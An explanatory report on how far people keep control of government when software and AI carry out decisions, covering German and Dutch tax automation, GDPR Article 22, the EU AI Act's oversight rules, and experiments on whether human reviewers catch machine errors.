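# Human control of government when AI carries out the decisions

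## How a government decision is divided between people and machines

Automated government decision-making is the use of software to do work that officials once did by hand in applying the law to particular people, such as calculating a tax bill, granting a benefit, choosing whom to inspect or sending out a fine. Governments have used ordinary computer programs for this since the 1960s, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Tax offices are heavy users. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a forum of more than 50 tax administrations. Over 90% of them were using or introducing AI in 2023, up from a little over 40% in 2018, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026). Their most common use for it was detecting fraud and evasion.

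Whether people still run a government that uses AI to carry out decisions depends on which decisions one looks at. Some people expect officials to have no role at all. The World Economic Forum (2026) asks readers to imagine a citizen who applies for housing benefit at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed the claim and the citizen has been approved, without any government employee logging in. But people must have decided earlier that the state would help with housing and who would qualify.

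### Four levels of decision

We can divide a government decision into four levels. First, somebody sets a goal, such as raising a certain amount of money while sparing people on low incomes. Somebody then writes rules that turn the goal into conditions and amounts. An office applies those rules to the facts of each person's case. Finally, somebody enforces the result against people who do not comply. When ministers promise to keep the "high-level" decisions, they usually mean the goals and the main rules, and by "implementation" they mean single cases and enforcement. The boundary between the two lies somewhere in the middle of rule-writing and is not sharp.

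The law also leaves officials more freedom in some places than in others. Discretion is the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. In a bound decision, the law and the facts allow only one. Most of a tax assessment is bound, because once the office has settled the income and the deductions, the amount follows by arithmetic. Opening a proceeding is often discretionary. Under section 86 of Germany's Fiscal Code, in the English text on Laweuro, a revenue authority chooses whether and when to open one, unless the law obliges it to act or to wait for an application.

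"Discretion" means something different at higher levels of government. *The Tale of Two Automated States*, which is about automation and administrative law, distinguishes decisions that apply the law to individuals or groups from decisions about how best to use public resources. An inspector deciding whether to audit a bakery chooses from a few options set by law, but the law hardly defines the options for a minister deciding whether to hire more inspectors or cut taxes.

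### One tax assessment, from parliament to the bank account

Take an employee in Stuttgart who drives to work and claims the cost against income tax.

Parliament sets the goals. Its members decided to tax income and to give commuters some relief. People make these choices in public, after debate. Machines can help even at this stage. For example, a model can forecast what each version of the relief would cost. If an AI system also drew up the versions, the members would be choosing from a list they had not written.

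Rule-writing continues long after the statute is written. Someone in a ministry or a computing centre has to decide what counts as the distance to work, which documents the office will require, and how large a claim must be to seem unusual. People mostly do this today, but some tax administrations are exploring machine-readable legislation, which would let an algorithm calculate the tax more directly from the law (OECD, *Tax Administration 2025*, 2025).

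Automation has gone furthest in deciding individual cases. Close to 90% of the administrations in the OECD survey fill in personal income tax returns before the taxpayer sees them, and in some countries a taxpayer who doesn't respond within a set period is treated as having agreed. Under section 155(4) of the German code, which Haufe prints, a tax office may assess tax solely by machine, using the information it holds and whatever the taxpayer has declared, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can send the case to an official by writing in the return's field for extra explanations, under the passage that Laweuro translates. If the Stuttgart driver leaves that field blank and the risk checks find nothing, the machine's assessment has full legal effect, and the driver can appeal against it like any other, as The Legal 500 explains.

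The share of cases that computers decide varies widely. In Baden-Württemberg, the German state around Stuttgart, it was 18% of income tax cases in 2025, according to the state's finance ministry (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026). In the Netherlands, the computer decided about 90% of some 11 million yearly tax returns, and officials handled those that fraud-risk rules flagged, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

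A machine can also settle a matter before there is any case to decide. Denmark's online tax system automatically rejects changes to an assessment that are inconsistent, highly improbable or at odds with other data. This happens more than a million times a year and affects over 500,000 taxpayers, who must then amend the entry or contact the tax office. Few of them contact the office, and the OECD account interprets this as a sign that the burden is small. That may be right, but some people with valid claims may instead have given up, and the published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

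The last step is enforcement, in which the tax office can order a bank to hand over money from the account of a driver who has not paid. A bank that had been receiving more than 1,000 such orders a year went to court over whether they needed an official's signature or name. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court held in December 2019 that orders issued with automatic equipment need no signature (ruling reproduced in Omnilex, 2019). An official may still have started the process, but a person could be more useful at this level by asking whether the debtor is ill or about to lose a home.

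### From the counter to the software

The standard account of how offices came to work like this is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002). It starts with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's name for officials who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion over what those citizens get.

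Such people once staffed the Dutch student-grant office. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and rang students to ask how they were getting on. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But to automate one step, the office had to standardise the steps before it, and officials had less room for judgement each year. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official accepted or rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. The later term for this arrangement is "human in the loop", meaning that the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it.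 Officials had formal authority, the legal right to make or sign the decision, but by Bovens and Zouridis's account they merely pressed a button in practice.

A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in great detail, and after that clerks typed in forms while the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student objected. Once students could enter their own data, the clerks began to disappear too, leaving a system-level bureaucracy of designers, managers, a help desk and some lawyers for complaints. Nobody watched the individual grant decisions, so the process was more automated than one with a human on the loop, where the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

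The Netherlands also automated speeding fines, and changed the law to suit the automated system. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Parliament then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras recorded number plates, and a central agency's computers sent out fixed fines. A missing sign no longer lowered the amount, because the new law did not permit a reduction and the agency had no staff equipped to consider one.

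Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who design the systems. Statutes contain vague terms, but a program needs precise ones, so a designer has to pick definitions. Designers also decide which databases to connect, which may force two agencies to use the same definition of "income". The student-grant system, for example, applied a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misreads a rule gets some files wrong, but a designer's misreading affects every file at once and is in effect the policy until somebody sues. Bovens and Zouridis therefore conclude that building and linking such systems amounts to "a form of legislation", which parliament ought to be able to check and amend.

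This account is based mainly on two Dutch agencies that processed huge numbers of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. They also think that some laws suit computers much better than others. A law with an if/then structure is easy to turn into a decision tree, while a goal-oriented law only lists the interests that an official must weigh. Later research partly supports them. In the studies that Zouridis and colleagues review, some front-line staff kept a good deal of freedom by choosing what to enter into the system, and one pair of researchers concluded that automation had hidden discretion without moving it.

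The sewing rule suggests that the old discretion was not worth keeping in every respect. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and staff relied on it too much. This looks like an early case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

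### Signing and controlling

In the 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues examined how well anyone could understand the finished systems for Dutch child benefit, where the computer made 77% of decisions in 2014, and income tax. Both systems had grown by additions over many years, and even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. The tax system's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide means-tested payments. When an office withdraws a wrong decision, staff sometimes cannot delete the corresponding entry and can only attach a note that it is inaccurate.

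A minister or senior manager must still approve each new application or data link before it goes live, and Zouridis and colleagues state that the formal structure of authority has not changed. Effective control demands more than formal authority, because it requires the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and have the change carried out. A minister whose own experts cannot find the rule has trouble with all three. At the Dutch fines agency, a small group of developers in a separate building from the main operation thinks up changes and proposes them to management. The group has no decision-making authority, but it steers much of the software's development.

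Delegating a government decision creates what economists would call a principal-agent problem, in which one party gives a task to another, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. ("Agent" here means any delegate, human or not.) Government is a chain of such pairs, from voters to parliament to ministers to officials. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that the chain works because each person in it responds to rewards and punishments, such as promotion and prison. Software doesn't respond to these incentives, so a person has to answer for what it does.

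Schmitz and Bryson think this is feasible. When a system obscures who is responsible, they blame the design of the system and of the institution around it, and they ask that the people who work with AI be able to verify that it functions correctly. Their view depends heavily on that condition, but checking takes time. The verification gap, the difference between what an official signs and what that official has time to check, can widen as the machine speeds up.

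### Fixed rules, scores and agents

Most of the systems described so far contain no AI, but even politicians can mistake them for AI. Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg's parliament asked about a remark they attributed to the finance minister, that AI systems were already processing 18% of income tax returns. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg paper, the ministry confirmed the figure but said the processing did not involve AI. For those returns, a conventional risk management system had found no reason to involve an official. The tax offices used AI only for tasks such as research, summaries and translation.

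In rule-based software of this sort, a person has written every branch. The code can be hard to read, as in the Dutch tax system, but each outcome follows from somebody's choice. In statistical scoring, a program calculates from past cases which features went together with, say, a false return, and then scores each new return. People choose the data, the thing to predict and the score at which an official should look at a return. They do not write the weights, and they may be unable to explain why one return scored higher than another. Tax offices often add newer methods on top of the old rules. PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025) reports that North Rhine-Westphalia began testing an AI module in four tax offices in May 2025 as a supplement to its existing risk system.

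An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. *Governing with agentic AI*, written by a working group of government officials and published by the OECD in September 2026, describes how agents differ from earlier tools, which mainly answered prompts. A person now sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system works out the steps and uses other software to carry them out. Several agents can divide up a task and work on it over a long period. For the Stuttgart return, an agent could fetch the employer's records, write to the driver about a doubtful claim, read the reply and draft the assessment, even though no programmer had specified that sequence.

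Part of the 2002 account does not hold for agents that can read ordinary language. Designers of rule-based systems had to settle the meaning of every vague term in advance, which gave them the discretion. An agent that reads ordinary language can instead interpret a vague term in each case. Discretion would then return to individual cases, as when grant officials decided them, but a machine would exercise it. For the same reason, computers could apply goal-oriented law, which Bovens and Zouridis thought poorly suited to them.

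### The claim and its two questions

Governments that automate tend to promise that machines will do the implementing and people will keep the high-level decisions. This implies that officials can hand over individual cases, enforcement, and perhaps much of the rule-writing, and still determine the government's overall direction.

The claim contains two questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. The first is whether those in charge control the machinery. If a minister decides that commuters should get more relief, does the Stuttgart driver's assessment change as the minister intended, and could the minister tell if it did not? The second is whether citizens control those in charge, through elections, courts, the press and the need to persuade other people to cooperate.

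A country could have honest elections but ministers who cannot control their own software, so voters would have firm control over ministers who control little themselves. It would be more worrying if software carried out every instruction exactly, because this would give ministers excellent control but remove the officials who sometimes question an instruction or tell a journalist about it. Schmitz and Bryson count that variety of conscience among the things that keep a state stable, and they warn that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, including those adopted by a legitimate government.

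## What the law reserves for human officials

Many governments have promised in law to keep people in charge, but these laws are weak evidence of what happens in government offices. Legislators have mostly relied on three techniques: forbidding decisions by machine alone, allowing full automation only where a decision involves no discretion, and requiring a competent person to oversee the machine.

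### Forbidding decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the article as a general prohibition, which an office can break even if nobody complains, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to invoke it.

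The prohibition has three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The last exception matters most for governments, because a state can write its own authorisation. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something such a law might cover. The Stuttgart driver's automatic tax assessment is therefore compatible with Article 22 in principle, as long as German law protects the driver well enough. According to the CJEU, the driver must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

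The word "solely" seems to let an office avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every output with a click. The CJEU addressed a version of this problem in the same case, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

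If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. The calculation was plainly automatic, and it affected OQ significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

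The case was about private lending, but the reasoning seems to carry over to public offices. If caseworkers in a benefits office reject nearly everyone whom a program scores as a likely fraudster, Article 22 probably still applies to the program even though the caseworkers sign the decisions. How far the reasoning extends is uncertain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The CJEU didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow the score for Article 22 to apply, so an office whose staff depart from it in one case out of ten might or might not be covered. A citizen would need the office's own statistics to find out.

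Article 22 itself may also change. The European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a package on data law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the package was still being negotiated in mid-2026, and agreement was expected in the first half of 2027.

### Automating only where there is nothing to choose

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a binding decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met. One provision that allows such automation is Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, under which a public broadcaster may automate its licence-fee notices, again only where it has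 no discretion or margin of assessment.

A 2016 law to modernise taxation introduced the general rule. It also made clear that an authority's duty to investigate the facts applies to automated proceedings, as *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* notes. Birner, in *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*, groups section 35a with a provision for social benefits and with section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, which allows the driver's automatic assessment. The tax provision is looser than section 35a. It depends on whether there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not mention discretion. The tax office's own risk software does most of the checking for such reasons, so its results largely determine which cases go to an official.

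Austria has been stricter. Its general procedure law requires a human to approve each decision, and the government accepts in its explanatory notes, published by the Austrian Parliament, that this rules out full automation. The government has therefore proposed to change the law, arguing that automated systems could make proceedings much more economical. Members of parliament were due to debate the bill in autumn 2026. The digital rights group epicenter.works warned them in an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), that under the bill authorities could issue decisions that no human had approved.

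Germany is moving the same way. The federal government's modernisation agenda of October 2025 includes plans for a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to the industry association Bitkom. Under their *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, the federal and state governments also intend to make it the default rule by the end of 2027 that a permit counts as granted if the authority has not responded within three months of the applicant submitting complete documents. Permits could then be granted without a decision by either an official or a machine.

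### The trouble with "reasonable"

Section 35a works only if people can tell a bound decision from a discretionary one. This is easy when the decision depends on arithmetic and much harder when it depends on words such as "reasonable", "necessary" or "reliable". Suppose the Stuttgart driver takes a longer route to work because the short one is always jammed. German income tax law lets commuters claim the longer route if they use it regularly and it is "obviously" better for traffic. Two sensible officials could disagree about whether a route that saves eight minutes is obviously better.

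German lawyers would not usually call this discretion, however, because they use the word for the freedom to choose what to do once the law's conditions are met. A vague condition is supposed to have one correct reading, which a court can substitute for the official's. Courts leave the authority a margin of assessment only in special fields, such as the marking of state exams. So an authority could not mark an exam entirely by machine under section 35a, but it could have a machine decide what counts as "reasonable" if another law permitted automation.

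The line therefore holds as a legal test, but it does not separate decisions that need judgement from decisions that don't. This mattered less when designers had to settle the meaning of every vague word in advance, because other people could find the number they had chosen and dispute it. If a language model judged the driver's particular route instead, the law would still classify the decision as bound, even though the model would be making the judgement that an official used to make.

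The courts still have the last word on what "obviously" means, but only in the cases that reach them, and few people will sue over a small sum of tax. A successful lawsuit, however, could do more good than it used to. If the tax office corrects the software after losing, the correction applies to every later case, whereas a ruling against one official might take years to change the habits of the others. This assumes that the office can find and change the relevant part of the system, which the Dutch tax office's own experts struggled to do.

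The German government hopes to reduce the problem by writing laws that computers can execute. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Modernisierungsagenda*, the printed version of the federal agenda, contains a plan called "Law as Code". The state would publish program code alongside a statute, as an open-source library that authorities and companies could build into their software. Only the statute in ordinary language would be legally binding, so it would prevail if the two conflicted. But somebody would have to notice the conflict first, and most people would deal only with the code. Publishing the code would at least let outsiders look for mistakes. Someone would still have to interpret "obviously", so either the drafters would have to choose a number or the program would have to refer the question to a person.

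### Requiring a competent overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows machines to do a great deal but sets conditions for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. These requirements can be met with a human either in the loop or on the loop.

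Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider, the company that develops the system, must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a strange legal requirement, because an inspector can't easily observe it and an official who is fully aware of the danger can still rely too much on the system after hours of approving files. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the requirement difficult to enforce. It also criticises the focus on providers as a poor way to address causes that lie in a system's design and the context of its use.

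The organisation that uses the system also has duties under Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it is free to arrange its own resources. Neither provision limits how many cases one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for a check. An agency could therefore appoint a well-trained official with full power to override the system and then send that official more files than anyone could read, which would leave a large verification gap even if the agency's paperwork were in order.

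The most demanding rule concerns systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where officials have the greatest power to detain people.

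Much government work falls outside the high-risk class. Recital 59 of the Act excludes tools for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities from its law-enforcement category, so the oversight duties probably don't apply to the Stuttgart assessment. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, legislators cite tools that score permit and licence applications as an example of systems that are not high-risk, but acknowledge that bias in these tools can restrict people's rights.

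That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those for law enforcement, employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all late, and starting on time would have been too costly.

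Public authorities can get still more time. A high-risk system in use before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a scoring system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the oversight duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR would cover the office in the meantime. The European Parliament and Council also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that the people operating their AI understand it well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding.

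### American and British rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Instead, the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies through memoranda such as M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before use, train the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular use by giving written reasons. A memorandum is also much easier to replace than a statute, and M-25-21 itself replaced one that the previous administration had issued about a year earlier.

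Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, an organisation may generally take significant decisions by machine alone if it informs the people concerned and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

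The British Act handles the rubber-stamp problem by counting a decision as solely automated when it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which is better than using the word "solely" alone. However, the Act also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The head of a government that wants to automate its offices would therefore have a say in what counts as human control of them. Parliament has to approve the regulations, so how well citizens are protected depends on how closely its members examine them.

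### Forty-one policies and two charges

These laws belong to a larger pattern, which Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents from around the world: laws, bills, official guidance, and material about some controversial American tools for scoring risk in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each emphasised, then compared the principles with research on how people work with algorithms.

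Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions. Many followed the GDPR, including laws in Kenya and Mauritius and a bill in Argentina. Green objects that adding even a token human takes a system outside the restriction, at least on the letter of the law. The restriction also doesn't cover many of the tools that anger the public, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Most of these policies let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but anyone harmed by the decision must know about the right and have the means to use it. Green wrote before the SCHUFA ruling, which weakens his point about token humans in the EU but doesn't help people in the other countries that copied the European wording.

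Another fourteen documents stressed that officials keep their discretion. For example, a Canadian federal directive requires a human to make the final decision where the impact on people is high. Green objects that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their freedom to override it often makes decisions worse. Experiments on reviewers give this claim a fair amount of support.

The last seven required "meaningful" oversight. None defined the term precisely, but Green identified three elements in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all relevant information without relying on its answer. He considers these either unlikely to help or extremely hard to achieve. For instance, officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the system.

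Green argues from this that people cannot do the job the policies assign them. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate, because a tool that would be unacceptable alone becomes acceptable once a person oversees it. If that person can't catch the errors, the public has a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can shift responsibility onto junior staff.

The child welfare department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, used the reasoning that worries him to defend a program it uses to predict which children will later be removed from their homes. The department said the program had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. By this argument, the program's safety depended on the vigilance of the staff.

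Allegheny is also where Green's first charge, that people cannot oversee algorithms, looks weakest. He cites an evaluation in which the county's staff overrode many of the program's errors. The department's confidence may therefore have been partly justified, and the charge is too strong as a universal claim. His charge about legitimacy is harder to prove than the one about ability. The documents show officials citing human discretion to defend their tools. To show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools, one would want cases in which an agency would otherwise have dropped the tool. Still, any agency can cite human discretion without first checking whether its reviewers catch errors. Green would instead make agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it.

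### What the human is for

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator, such as a junior member of staff, takes the blame. That operator may have had little control over what happened. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the system and its makers. She drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

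Human-oversight rules can expose a government caseworker to blame for decisions that other people shaped. The caseworker's name is on the rejected benefit claim, while the people who chose the AI system's data and set its threshold work elsewhere. If the rejection turns out to be wrong, an inquiry will find that the caseworker had the formal authority to override it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think lawmakers go wrong when they notice that an algorithm lacks something, such as compassion or common sense, and add a human to supply it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". It is a mistake because combining a person with a machine creates new problems, such as a reviewer who loses the habit of checking. The three law professors disagree about how good algorithms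 are, so their argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of machines.

"Humans in the Loop" proposes regulating the person and the machine as one system, and above all deciding what the person is there to do. It lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility, and slowing the process down. Another role, the "warm body", exists mainly to preserve a job. Someone who corrects errors needs time, expertise and information that the machine lacks. Someone who slows the process down needs only the power to make it wait, and someone who bears responsibility may only need to be named on a form. A law that just requires "human oversight" lets the agency choose the role, and naming someone to bear responsibility costs the agency the least.

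Crootof and colleagues find better models in the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and they recommend considering the technology, the people and the organisation together. For a tax office, this might mean limiting the number of files per reviewer and testing reviewers with planted errors. They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act requires the overseer to have authority and support, but it still doesn't specify what the overseer should achieve.

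### The case for weak review

Keeping human reviewers can be defended even if Green is right that most of them catch few errors. A person who signs a decision can be questioned by a judge or a journalist, and can listen to someone whose circumstances don't fit the form. A government that needs thousands of officials to sign its decisions also depends on their cooperation, and some may refuse an outrageous instruction even if they never notice an ordinary mistake. This protects citizens against those in charge, whereas catching errors mostly helps those in charge control the machinery.

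This is a reasonable defence, but it treats a right of appeal and a responsible signatory as inseparable, when a state can have one without the other. A right of appeal doesn't require a human in the original decision, as the Stuttgart driver's automatic assessment shows. If appeals are what matters, a state might do better to automate the simple decisions and spend the savings on people who have time to hear objections properly. A responsible signatory is worth having only if that person can refuse to sign without being punished. Otherwise, the signature does little more than give the public someone to blame, as Elish feared.

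The part of the defence that relies on appeals also depends on appeals staying easy, and some governments are making them harder while they automate. In Germany, people often have to object to the authority itself before they can go to court. This can be a nuisance, but it is also a cheap way to have a decision reconsidered. To shorten proceedings, the federal and state governments have agreed that from the end of 2027 this step should apply only where a statute expressly requires it. Tax objections come under separate legislation, so the driver would keep this route, but many people with other disputes would have to start with a lawsuit. In Austria, according to epicenter.works' *AVG*, an annex to its open letter, the bill would give citizens two weeks to contest an automated decision and the authority two months to annul it on its own initiative.

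## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Oversight laws are based on the assumption that a competent official who reviews a wrong decision will usually notice the error. Researchers test this by giving people machine advice, some of it deliberately bad, and counting how often they follow the bad advice. Most of the results support the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes. But reviewers have done well in a few recent trials.

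### Trusting the machine and trusting one's prejudices

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three Dutch experiments in 2023. They tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice when it matches what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

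In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

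The finding on automation bias only compares deference to a machine with deference to a human expert. An official who trusts both equally, but too much, would show no bias by this measure and still approve wrong decisions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

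One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs to the same extent. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among participants with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those with the generic AI.

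However, the overseers often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most overseers would have earned more by always following the AI, because they missed out on its accuracy, yet they still followed it often enough to pick up its prejudice.

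A fair algorithm doesn't guarantee fair decisions. In ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis describes a formal model in which removing protected traits such as gender from an algorithm can widen the gap between groups if the person using its advice is biased. Testing only the software will miss this, so Gillis, like Crootof and colleagues, wants regulators to assess the software and its users together.

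### Pairs compared with the better partner

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

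People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The first comparison shows whether AI helps staff, but the second is more relevant to an oversight law because it bears on whether staff improve on the AI.

Whether adding a human reviewer improves the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Where people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the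 pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

If that is right, human review helps most where the machine performs poorly, but governments presumably prefer to automate where the machine performs well. Review would also help less as AI improves. The systems in these experiments are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

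Giving people an explanation, or the AI's level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for the AI Act, which expects overseers to interpret a system's output. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. They also compared only performance measures such as accuracy, and a claimant may value a person who listens even if that person is right slightly less often.

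### Newer tests with language models

Later experiments mostly confirm that reviewers miss many errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

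People may not learn from experience that an AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. For some participants, the model argued for the wrong answer every time. Participants who weren't told the correct answers went along with this model 48% of the time, and they trusted a model that was always right no more than the one that was always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed the always-wrong model 21% of the time and the always-right model 67% of the time.

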